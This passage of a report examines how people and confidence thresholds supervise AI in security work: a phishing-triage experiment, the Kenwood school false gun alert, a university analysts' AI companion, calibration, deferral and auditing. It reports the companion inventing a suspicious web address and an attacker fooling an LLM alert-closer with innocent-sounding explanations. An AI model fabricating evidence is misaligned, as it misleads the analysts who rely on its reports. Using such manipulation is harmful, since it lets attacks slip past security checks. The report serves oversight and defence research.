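Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking, and notes that those who saw the verdicts spent about 50% longer on malicious emails. This conclusion is less certain than the one about missed attacks. Each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the results are compatible with the verdicts making analysts anywhere from 13 percentage points more accurate to 24 points less accurate. The emails were also hard to judge, as analysts without AI got nearly half of them wrong.

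The finding about missed attacks also has a weakness. Analysts who saw the verdicts reached the planted miss somewhere in the last 20 emails, after five that the agent had called malicious, so some may have missed it because they were tired or thought they had already found the attacks. The third group saw its emails in the same order, so a comparison with that group could separate this effect from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report how many of the planted errors it missed.

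### Emails the agent calls safe

Microsoft responds by letting the agent close the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts review only the rest. Its product already worked this way at the time of the experiment. Bono calculates that if the agent made no mistakes, these analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. Under more pessimistic assumptions, they would find about three times as many.

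This conclusion suits a company that sells the agent, but acting on it would leave no one to catch the attacks the agent misses. When Bono assumed an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, the agent and its analysts together caught 70%, while analysts without AI caught 79%. Adjusting for experience shrank the difference to four points, which wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference.

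Human review was still useful. Analysts caught 54% of the planted misses even with the wrong verdict in front of them. If five of every 100 emails that the agent labels safe are malicious, an analyst would take about three hours to review all 100 and would catch two or three of the five. (Bono's paper labels the review times as seconds, but they add up only as minutes.) A bank might gladly pay for an hour or so of work per attack caught.

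The alternative is to redesign the review, for example by hiding the verdict until the analyst has decided. At the rates in the experiment, analysts would then catch about four of the five attacks in roughly four hours. They would also wrongly flag about 33 harmless emails instead of 13, and someone would have to sort those out.

Most companies probably can't do this for every email, but they could do it for emails sent to people with access to money or administrator accounts. For the rest, analysts could review a small random sample without seeing the agent's verdicts. They would catch only a few of the agent's misses, but they could estimate the total, which no one can do if the agent's decisions are final.

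### The Kenwood alert, minute by minute

At Kenwood, unlike in the phishing experiment, a reviewer's decision had to reach other people. The timeline below follows the account by Baltimore County Public Schools, with details of the earlier steps from Matthews.

| Time on October 20, 2025 | What people did | Did supervision work? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the images and forwarded the alert | Not fully |
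| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it | Yes |
| 7:06–7:17 p.m. | The principal did not notice the cancellation | No |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct | No |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first patrol arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | No |

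Omnilert's reviewers were the first people who could have stopped the alert. They usually stop false alarms. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reach the school system, and fewer than four of those need the police. The students' lawyers say the reviewers missed the error, but forwarding a doubtful picture to someone who knows the school may have been reasonable.

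The next check worked well. The three officials overruled the software despite its reported confidence, so they showed no sign of automation bias.

The principal did not see the cancellation at first. The Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. By the principal's account, the cancellation went unnoticed until the principal had watched the video, tried to contact the safety staff who had cancelled the alert, and heard from police that officers had cleared the grounds. The principal had examined the evidence but had not established whether the alert was still active.

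None of the published accounts describes the school's police officer or the precinct later checking the alert's status either, even though a police representative had helped cancel it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control over alert notices once the police are involved.

The four students sued in November 2026, and no court has ruled on their claims. Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn* (2026) reports their allegation that the principal sent a screenshot of the footage to the school's officer without checking that the alert was active, and that the officer forwarded it to the police. According to the complaint, six police cars were at the scene by 7:21, two minutes before the first arrival time given by the school system. The complaint also alleges that one officer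 told the students afterwards that "AI is not the best". Omnilert, the police and the school system declined to comment on the lawsuit.

*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also alleges that officials introduced the software with "no standards or protocols" to protect students against false alerts. The school system did describe a procedure for checking alerts, but the inspector general couldn't confirm that the principals had attended training on the system, because nobody provided attendance records.

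The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which scans for objects and doesn't factor in race. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police if the students had been white, which can't be determined from a finding about the software.

The arrangement at Kenwood made this kind of failure likely, because any recipient who missed the cancellation could restart the police response alone. If each of the 15 recipients had an independent 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling for help, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. Alerting more people makes it more likely that someone will catch a missed gun, but also that someone will revive a false alarm.

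The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. In *Omnilert Litigation*, the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law propose that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending anyone. These changes would probably help more than training because they don't depend on a worried principal noticing a text message.

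### An AI companion in a university's security team

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how analysts supervise an AI during ordinary work. Two of the researchers spent about 14 months as analysts in a university's security operations centre, the team that reviews its security alerts. They built an AI "companion" that investigates an alert and drafts a report, which an analyst can edit, file or throw away. The companion can look things up but can't change anything, so a bad investigation wastes only time. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026.

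The analysts kept the companion's evidence more often than its judgement. They reused at least part of its text for 91% of the alerts but kept its verdict for only 67%, and they deleted its recommended action from about a third of the reports. Often they had context that the companion lacked. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, which usually looks suspicious but is normal at a university where students run their own devices.

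Analysts also caught some clear mistakes. In one report, the companion described malware as if it had been found on a computer, though the alert had mentioned it only as background. In another, it made up a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any of its searches. An analyst discovered the error by asking where the address had come from.

Banstola and colleagues take this as some reassurance that analysts don't trust AI too much. But when the analysts disagreed with the companion, they made its verdict less serious 34 times and more serious only twice. The published counts also imply that they agreed with all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts, the cases where Microsoft's analysts did worst. The companion may have been right all 38 times, but nobody reinvestigated the alerts independently, so the study can't show how many attacks both the companion and the analysts missed.

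The companion's early reports gave search results as text, and analysts didn't want to rely on them. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the search tools attach screenshots of the original web pages, which the language model couldn't have invented because it produced only text. Analysts used the companion on about 1% of alerts in the first four weeks and 48% in the last four, although other improvements and growing familiarity probably contributed to the increase. Analysts can quickly confirm a result from a screenshot, but they can't tell from it whether the companion missed a search it should have made.

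Other conditions were also favourable. Managers had picked experienced analysts, who chose which alerts to give the companion and knew that it was experimental. Staff might be less cautious at a company that requires them all to use an approved product.

### When supervision works

These cases and Bainbridge's argument suggest that human supervisors need time, authority, independent evidence and practice to be effective. These inferences are plausible, but no experiment has yet tested all four together.

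How much time a supervisor needs depends on the evidence. Two minutes was enough to see that a photograph contained no gun, while the three analysts who used the university's companion most took a median of 8 to 21 minutes per alert. Supervisors also need to be able to take that time without being penalized. Bono's analysts earned more if they worked quickly, and many real analysts are effectively rewarded for speed too, when managers count the alerts they close.

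Authority means that the supervisor's decision stops the action. The officials at Kenwood could cancel the alert in Omnilert's system, but their decision didn't stop a phone call from restarting the response. Similarly, an analyst might mark an alert about a suspended account as false, but the account would stay locked until another department read the message.

Independent evidence comes from a source that the AI's mistake can't affect, such as a phone call to the account's owner or a guard's view from across the street. It also helps if supervisors decide before they see the AI's verdict, so that the verdict doesn't influence what they look for.

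Security teams could give analysts practice at catching errors by planting false "safe" verdicts, much as airports sometimes add a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then tell the screener that it was a test. Analysts would see errors more often and get feedback on the ones they missed. They should probably also investigate some alerts without AI. One of the university's analysts said near the end of the study, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", and Bainbridge would have worried that this analyst was losing skills.

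Warning supervisors about automation bias is unlikely to be enough to make them catch errors, even though the EU's AI Act will require that they be able to stay aware of it. The analysts in Bono's study knew that one in 20 of the agent's "safe" verdicts was wrong, and almost half of them still missed the planted attack.

A single trial could test all four conditions by varying them independently. Half the analysts would get two minutes per case and the other half five. Half could reverse the AI's action themselves, while the others could only recommend reversing it. Half would have a second source of evidence and decide before seeing the AI's verdict, and half would practise on planted errors beforehand. With eight analysts in each of the 16 combinations, the trial would need 128. Every analyst would count towards all four comparisons, so each comparison would have 64 analysts on each side.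 That would usually be enough to detect a condition that cut the share of missed attacks from 46% to 23%, though not to show which conditions work only in combination.

The planted errors should be much rarer than the two in 25 that Bono used. At one in 100, each analyst would need between three and eight hours to reach an error, so the trial would take about a working day per person. The trial should also continue until the account is unlocked or the patrol turns back, because the Kenwood case would count as a success if spotting the error were enough.

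## Whether a system can tell when it may be wrong

People can't check every decision, so many designs, like Blackpoint's, pass a case to a person only when the software's confidence is low. Engineers call this *deferral*, and the share of decisions the system makes itself is its *coverage*. Deferral only works if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Language models usually are, but the difference is often small. Their confidence scores are also often much too high, and attackers can raise them further.

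### Where a confidence score comes from

Most machine-learning software calculates a probability before making a decision. A language model does this for every word it writes, so an engineer can look up the probabilities it gave "allow" and "deny". This takes almost no extra computation, but some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities.

Another method is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 45 out of 50 answers are "allow", the confidence is 90%. This works with any model but takes many times as much computation. It measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a high score.

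The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers show a model the question and its own answer, then ask for a confidence score from 0 to 100. In a variant, they ask whether the answer is true or false and use the probability the model assigns to "true" as the score.

It isn't clear which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons contradict each other, and finds that the best method can depend on how researchers measure it, even for the same answers. Small models' stated confidence is particularly uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models small enough to run on a laptop state almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

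### How to measure calibration

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the decisions it makes at 90% confidence are right. One error can't show that a system is miscalibrated. Even the alleged 90% probability in the Kenwood case would be compatible with good calibration if nine out of ten such alerts were real. Researchers therefore need many decisions for which they know the ground truth. They group these by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy, as in this invented example:

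| Confidence | Decisions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 570 (95%) | 4 points |
| 90% | 300 | 240 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the decisions. Here it is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4 percentage points.

The *Brier score* can be calculated without grouping decisions. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A decision made at 99% confidence scores 0.0001 if it is right and 0.98 if it is wrong, which means the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily.

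Deferral requires more than good calibration. The system in the table is right 87% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 87% confidence for every decision, but nobody could tell which decisions to check. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ranking is 50% if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 100% if every correct decision has higher confidence than every wrong one.

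### Results for language models

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. Guessing among the four options and reporting 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105).

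More recent models can still be very overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 reported an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro also reported 98% but was right only 84% of the time. On harder questions about a folder of financial documents, GPT-5.6 still reported about 98%, but its accuracy fell to about 82%. Sánchez warns that some of the results on this harder test depend on the grading method. Still, a company that had checked the model's calibration only on charts would have trusted its confidence far too much on the documents.

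*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. A version of GPT-5.6 was asked to choose unsolved mathematical problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average estimate for the 87 valid problems was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Choosing problems this way probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because it favours problems whose difficulty the model has underestimated. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

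Agreement between repeated answers can mislead too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each hard science question 50 times. With GPT-4.1, an older model, at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller model was less consistent but about equally accurate. On 50 of the questions, agreement, stated confidence and the true-or-false method were all weak guides to which answers were right, and none was clearly better than the others.

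Engineers can often correct miscalibration without retraining the model. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) studied a small model that answers predefined questions about security incidents, invoices and other office work. Unusually, the model was underconfident, since its confidence averaged 55% but 77% of its answers were correct. Nandakishore used *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant chosen on 200 cases reduced the calibration error on 200 new cases from 20 points to 4. But this method hardly changes the order of the scores, so it does little to help a model that is often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

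Choosing a threshold is also easy to get wrong. Nandakishore wanted at most 10% of the accepted decisions to be wrong and found a threshold that achieved 9% on the first 200 cases. On the new cases, 14% were wrong. The main reason was that Nandakishore had used the same cases to correct the confidence scores, with a more flexible method than temperature scaling, and to choose the threshold. The errors on those cases therefore looked rarer than they really were. In one accepted decision, the model misjudged the severity of a security incident with a corrected confidence of 100%. (The "right" answers came from another AI model, so some of these errors may not be real.)

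A system with poor confidence scores may have to defer almost every case. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), researchers required a system to be 95% accurate on the cases it decided itself. The system could decide almost none of them using the language model's raw probability, but it could decide 42% using a calibrated score that drew on other evidence.

### The rule for deferral

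The confidence a system needs before it acts depends on the harm each option could cause. The standard rule comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). Under this rule, the system compares the average harm from each option and chooses the one with the least.

Let *p* be the probability that a request is legitimate. Suppose that a false accept costs 1,000, a false reject costs 20 and asking a person costs 5. The average costs are then:

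- Allow: 1,000 × (1 − *p*)
- Refuse: 20 × *p*
- Ask a person: 5

Allowing has no greater expected loss than asking when 1,000 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 5, which means *p* is at least 0.995. Refusing has no greater expected loss than asking when 20 × *p* ≤ 5, which means *p* is at most 0.25. The system should ask when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.995.

| Probability that the request is legitimate | Cost of allowing | Cost of refusing | Cost of asking | Best choice |
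|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 19.98 | 5 | Allow |
| 90% | 100 | 18 | 5 | Ask |
| 10% | 900 | 2 | 5 | Refuse |

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to determine which side of each threshold *p* is on, not the exact value of *p*. A request that is 99.6% likely to be legitimate gets the same treatment as one that is 99.99% likely.

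*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies the same reasoning to alerts about network traffic, except that its system either closes an alert or passes it on for investigation. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should pass on any alert with at least a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being an attack. The paper adds a safety rule that also passes on "high uncertainty" alerts, defined as those with a 45–55% chance, but these are all above the 9% threshold already, so the rule never changes anything. Decisions are doubtful when the chance of an attack is close to the threshold, which is rarely near 50%.

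Chow's rule, as applied here, also assumes that the person always decides correctly. Suppose instead that the reviewer lets through 10% of hostile requests. Asking then costs 5 + 100 × (1 − *p*), and the system should refuse whenever *p* is below 0.875 instead of 0.25. The analysts in Bono's experiment did worse than this, missing 17–18% of malicious emails even without an AI to mislead them. A company with unreliable reviewers should therefore refuse many more requests automatically, or find better reviewers.

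### What overconfidence does to the rule

Suppose the software reports a 99.5% chance that each of 1,000 requests is legitimate, but only 97% of them are, an error of 2.5 percentage points. The rule allows them all, so the company lets in 30 hostile requests instead of the 5 it expected. These cost it 30,000, six times the 5,000 it would have cost to ask a person about every request.

Overconfidence does less damage at the threshold for refusing requests than at the threshold for approving them. If the system reports a 25% chance that a request is legitimate and the true chance is 40%, the expected loss from refusing is 8 instead of 5. Underconfidence mostly wastes reviewers' time, because the system defers requests that it could have decided safely.

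Calibration therefore matters most at the upper threshold, but it is also hard to check there. To show that fewer than 0.5% of the allowed requests are hostile, somebody has to investigate about 600 of them, each well enough to be sure, and find that none are hostile.

Even a well-calibrated score can become overconfident when the base rate changes. Suppose 99.5% of requests with a certain score are legitimate in a quiet month. If hostile requests of every kind then become ten times as common, only about 95% of requests with the same score will be legitimate, and the average loss from allowing one will rise from 5 to about 48. The system is most overconfident during a wave of attacks, when errors are also most likely to occur together.

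Researchers knew about this weakness by 2010, when *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* cited earlier work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

### The ETH Zurich study of phone permissions

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Huawei tested deferral on access decisions in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025). They recruited 307 phone users in Britain and the United States, who each wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences and then decided whether popular apps could use their camera, microphone, location, contacts, calendar or photos. Some requests came with a scenario, such as pressing a button to phone a driver, while others gave only the app and the permission. The participants made 14,682 decisions, excluding those where they were unsure or said they would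 never use the feature.

GPT-4o then made the same decisions with each person's statement in its instructions. It agreed with the person 70.4% of the time, compared with 66.5% without the statement. Groschupp and colleagues used the probability of the model's decision as its confidence, and examined what would happen if the system deferred to the user when confidence fell below certain thresholds.

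With strict thresholds of 100% for allowing and 50% for refusing, the system decided 64.3% of the cases itself. It never allowed anything the user would have refused, but in 30% of its decisions it refused something the user would have allowed.

The zero is less impressive than it seems, because the system with strict thresholds must have allowed very few requests automatically and so had little chance to allow one wrongly. The study's other figures imply that GPT-4o, without any thresholds, refused about 65% of all requests and that 30% of those refusals contradicted the user. The figures for the system with strict thresholds are almost identical, so nearly all of its automatic decisions must have been refusals, and it must have deferred almost every request that GPT-4o would have allowed.

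It still did better than refusing every request, which would have matched the users' decisions 56% of the time. But on a real phone, the owner would have to overrule many refusals and also answer the remaining 36% of requests.

Groschupp and colleagues also chose these thresholds from results on the same decisions and didn't test them on new people. Nandakishore's threshold did worse on new cases, and these might too. Groschupp and colleagues also don't report how many requests the system allowed. If it allowed only 30, for example, the true error rate could be as high as about 10% even though none of the 30 was an error.

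Some of the refusals may have been right. The researchers showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions and the reasons it gave. When the model had refused something that the participant had allowed, 60% of participants said afterwards that they agreed with the model. If that held for all the refusals, only about 12% of the automatic decisions would remain in dispute. But the participants had just read an argument for one side, and the study can't show whether they agreed because they had been wrong or because the argument was persuasive.

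The study has other limits:

- It assumes honest apps. Some requested more access than they needed, but none tried to manipulate the model.
- The participants' decisions had no consequences for their own phones.
- GPT-4o is now an old model, and its confidence was more informative than that of the newer GPT-4.1. GPT-4o was more confident when more participants agreed with its decision (a correlation of 0.51). GPT-4.1's average confidence was 97%, and it had no significant correlation with the participants' views.
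- GPT-5 doesn't reveal its probabilities, so the same method wouldn't work with it.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose a company wants the system to rule out the right answer in at most 1% of cases:

1. Engineers collect 999 past requests that the model didn't learn from and establish whether each was legitimate or hostile.
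2. They give each request a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
3. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.93.
4. For a new request, the system calculates a score for each possible answer and rules out any answer that scores above 0.93.
5. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise it defers to a person.

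For example, if the model gives a new request a 97% chance of being legitimate, "legitimate" scores 0.03 and "hostile" scores 0.97. The system rules out "hostile" and allows the request. If the model gives it an 80% chance, the scores are 0.20 and 0.80. The system rules out neither answer, so it defers.

The guarantee depends on the new request coming from the same source as the 999 old ones. If it does, its score for the right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The system rules out the right answer only if that score is in the top ten, which has a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%.

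This guarantee has two weaknesses. It limits the error rate across all requests, including those the system defers, so the rate can be higher among the requests the system decides itself. If the limit is 1% and the system decides only 20% of requests, up to 5% of its decisions could be wrong. The limit also applies to the average over hostile and legitimate requests. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, the system could allow every attack and still stay under the 1% limit.

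Engineers can fix the second problem by choosing a separate threshold for each answer, using only past attacks to decide when to rule out "hostile". For a 1% error rate they need at least 99 past attacks. With fewer, the method can never rule out "hostile", so the system can't allow anything by itself. Many companies don't have records of 99 different attacks.

The most important condition for the guarantee is that new cases resemble old ones. A new office, a merger or a change of login software can make them differ. Engineers can collect new cases and recalculate the threshold, but the guarantee doesn't hold until they do.

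### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the model's training data. A common method turns each input into a list of numbers that describes it and measures its distance from the nearest training examples. Engineers might set the system to flag any input farther away than 99% of ordinary inputs and send it to a person, even when the model's confidence is high.

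A separate check is useful because a model can be extremely confident about unfamiliar inputs. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a model to recognise malicious software and then tested it on harmless programs built with unfamiliar tools. The model had been almost perfect on familiar kinds of software, but it gave 18% of these harmless programs a score above 0.999 for being malicious, so a confidence threshold would not have caught those errors.

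Language models' confidence also gets less reliable on unfamiliar questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers asked a model each question several times and averaged the confidence it stated when it gave its most common answer. The calibration error was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of questions and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced both, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still 18.2 points.

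Missing information can have a similar effect. When Nandakishore removed the messages from customer service cases, the model's accuracy fell by 47 points, from 80% to 33%, but its average confidence fell by only 11 points.

The main difficulty with these detectors is that most unfamiliar things are harmless. People buy new phones, change jobs and travel. In Canale's simulation of a large technology company, one detection system treated a program that had never run there before as a sign of danger. It caught 70% of attacks that used new malicious programs, but only 5% when employees also installed 300 new harmless programs a day, because the system gives less weight to signs that appear often.

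### Attackers who choose their inputs

Conformal prediction and detectors of unfamiliar inputs both use past cases to judge new ones. But attackers look for requests that the system will get wrong, rather than picking them at random from those past cases.

This breaks the condition behind conformal prediction's guarantee. A 1% error rate on ordinary requests does not predict the error rate on requests designed to cause errors. Attackers can also often try repeatedly. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

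An attacker has to look ordinary to get past a detector of unfamiliar inputs. A thief who uses a stolen account from the owner's own computer during working hours may look more familiar than the owner logging in on holiday. The detector still forces attackers to be more careful and can catch those who aren't. But a low score for unfamiliarity is poor evidence that a request is safe.

Canale tested how well a confidence threshold works under this kind of pressure. In the simulation, a language model examined security alerts and could close those it considered harmless. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. Canale then let it close an alert only if its confidence was at least 90% and a separate risk score was low. This kept at least one alert open for 6 of the 17 attacks, but added about five false alarms a day. The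 model still closed every alert for the other 11 because it wrongly judged them harmless with high confidence.

Canale also tested an attacker that added innocent-sounding explanations to its activity, checked whether the model closed the alert, and tried again if it hadn't. Among attacks that the small model had originally recognised, 22% got past it on the first attempt and 56% within eight. The confidence and risk limits reduced the 56% to 30%. For Gemini 4, a much stronger model, they reduced the share from 17% to 8%. The limits roughly halved the attacker's success in both cases, which is valuable but far from a guarantee that attacks will be caught.

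A threshold can also fail without an attacker. Canale trained another small model on examples that all had a confidence of 90%. The model learned to output 90% confidence for every alert, so the 90% threshold never stopped it.

The attacker did worst against a version in which ordinary software sent the riskiest alerts to people, bypassing the language model. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 35%. Like limits set by type of action, routing alerts this way doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

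### Testing confidence under attack

A convincing test would need attackers who adapt. The company would first freeze the model and its thresholds so that nobody could adjust them after seeing the results. An independent team would then try to get hostile requests accepted. The team should know how the system works and learn what a real attacker would learn, such as whether a login succeeded. Some of the team's methods should be absent from the system's training data.

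Testers should report the share of attacks that the system allowed by itself after one, ten and 100 attempts. Trying each attack only once can be very misleading, as the rise from 22% to 56% in Canale's simulation shows. The 300 error-free cases needed to show an error rate below 1% should be independent attacks, not small variations on the same one.

The system would also have to handle ordinary requests during the test, because otherwise it could get a perfect result by deferring everything. If its coverage of legitimate requests fell from 95% to 60% during the attack, reviewers would have to check eight times as many legitimate requests. An attacker might cause this deliberately, by making so many harmless requests look doubtful that a tired reviewer approves the hostile one among them. The testers should therefore follow each deferred attack until a person has decided on it, and count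 it as a success for the attacker if the person lets it in.

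## Whether a system can find and correct its errors afterwards

Some wrong decisions get past every check beforehand, so a security system also needs a way to find them later. Systems can do this fairly well when new evidence arrives, such as a complaint, an audit or a failed test. A language model that reconsiders its own decision without new evidence does much worse and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

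### Missing feedback

Because wrongly refused people complain and intruders don't, engineers who adjust the software in response to complaints get many reasons to make it more lenient and almost none to make it stricter. Suppose they loosen the threshold each quarter by enough to halve the complaints, with these invented results:

| Quarter | Complaints about wrong refusals | Intruders admitted |
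|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2 |
| 2 | 200 | 5 |
| 3 | 100 | 12 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 |

The engineers have only the middle column, which looks like steady improvement.

Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, which finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. The lender therefore lacks outcomes for the people it refused, while a security system that relies on complaints mostly lacks them for the people it admitted. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) points out that a program in this position may never observe the consequences of its own errors.

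Retraining on one-sided data can push a model to an extreme. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simple model that is retrained only on the cases it accepted. All of these turned out well, so retraining moves the model's one adjustable number to the highest value allowed. A security model retrained only on justified complaints would have the same problem, because every new example would be somebody it should have admitted. If engineers retrain only after discovering a break-in, the model can instead drift towards refusing too many people.

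### Random audits

The remedy is to choose decisions at random, whether or not anyone has complained, and investigate each one thoroughly enough to establish the right answer.

The rule that *n* cases without an error put the error rate below about 3/*n* applies here too. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean audit:

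(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 audits that find no errors. At ten minutes each, they would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work. If the auditors find one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of audits, so they need roughly 47,000 audits to show the same thing. With an error rate just below 1 in 10,000, a company that accepts a million requests a day could be admitting almost 100 intruders a day.

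Users can help find people the system admitted by mistake. Just after admitting people, the software could ask one in 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to confirm the sign-in on their phone. At 30 seconds each, 30,000 checks would take users 250 hours. A check would expose most thieves who had only a password, but not one who had also stolen the phone. Staff would still have to investigate each failed check, because some people will have left their phone at home.

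Auditors can also check doubtful cases more often, as long as they allow for this when they calculate the error rate. Suppose they check 10% of the 10,000 most doubtful accepted requests and 0.1% of the other 990,000. They would then count each intruder found in the doubtful group as ten and each one found in the other group as 1,000. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* mentions a similar correction for predictive policing, where police discover crimes only in the areas they patrol and then patrol those areas more. But this method leaves a lot of uncertainty about the larger group, which could still contain about 3,000 intruders even if all 990 audits there found none.

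### Drift, rollback and retraining

A model can get worse without anyone changing it, because new requests gradually stop resembling the training data. Engineers call this *drift* and look for it by tracking the kinds of requests that arrive, the share of requests the software refuses, and the error rate in audits.

Suppose the software handles 20,000 requests a day and normally refuses about 200. Chance alone would give the number of refusals a standard deviation of about 14, so 290 in one day is a clear sign that something has changed. The count doesn't show whether the cause is an attack, a popular new phone or a fault in the software.

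Slow drift is harder to notice. If refusals fell by 1% a week, the daily number would drop by only about two each week, but after a year the software would be refusing 41% fewer requests. An alarm that compared each week with the previous one would probably never go off. Engineers should also compare current results with those from a fixed period in the past, and regularly test the software on a fixed set of old attacks.

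The fastest repair is usually a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version of the model and its thresholds. This prevents more errors of the same kind but doesn't undo the existing ones. If the faulty version ran for nine days and made 180,000 decisions, engineers can run the earlier version on the same recorded requests and ask people to review only the cases where the two versions disagree, which might be a few hundred. If the faulty version let in an intruder, staff still have to end the session, remove any permissions that version granted and find out what the intruder copied. Wrongful blocks need less work if they expire by themselves. If engineers had released the newer version to stop a new kind of attack, a rollback can also let that attack through again.

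Retraining takes longer but can remove the cause. Engineers add the corrected cases to the training data, train a new version and compare it with the old one on cases that neither was trained on. They should include the old attacks in this comparison, because training a model to handle one kind of request better can make it worse at another.

### Corrections that make things worse

Automatic correction can also reverse right decisions, and most decisions are right. Suppose the software reviews 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Reversing every flagged decision would fix 90 errors but create 495 new ones, raising the total from 100 to 505.

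In general, if *a* is the share of decisions that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong decisions that the review repairs and *s* the share of right decisions that it spoils, the review helps only when

(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *s*.

If a system is right 99% of the time, reviewing its decisions raises accuracy only if the review is more than 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. The more accurate a system is, the harder it is to improve through review.

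Attackers can corrupt a system's training data with false feedback. Suppose a web shop has confirmed the outcome of 100 sign-ins through a particular network service, and 60 were thefts. An attacker opens some accounts, signs in through the same service and sends 300 complaints about wrongful refusals. If the shop accepts them all, the share of thefts in its training data for that service falls from 60% to 15%, and the retrained model will rate sign-ins through it as much less risky. A thief who persuades a help desk to restore a stolen account does the same on a smaller scale, because the records then list a correct suspension as a mistake.

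A company should therefore treat a complaint as a reason to investigate, and retrain the model only on cases that somebody has investigated. It can also limit how many training examples come from one account or network. These measures slow corrections to the model, but a locked-out customer can get back in without waiting for it to change.

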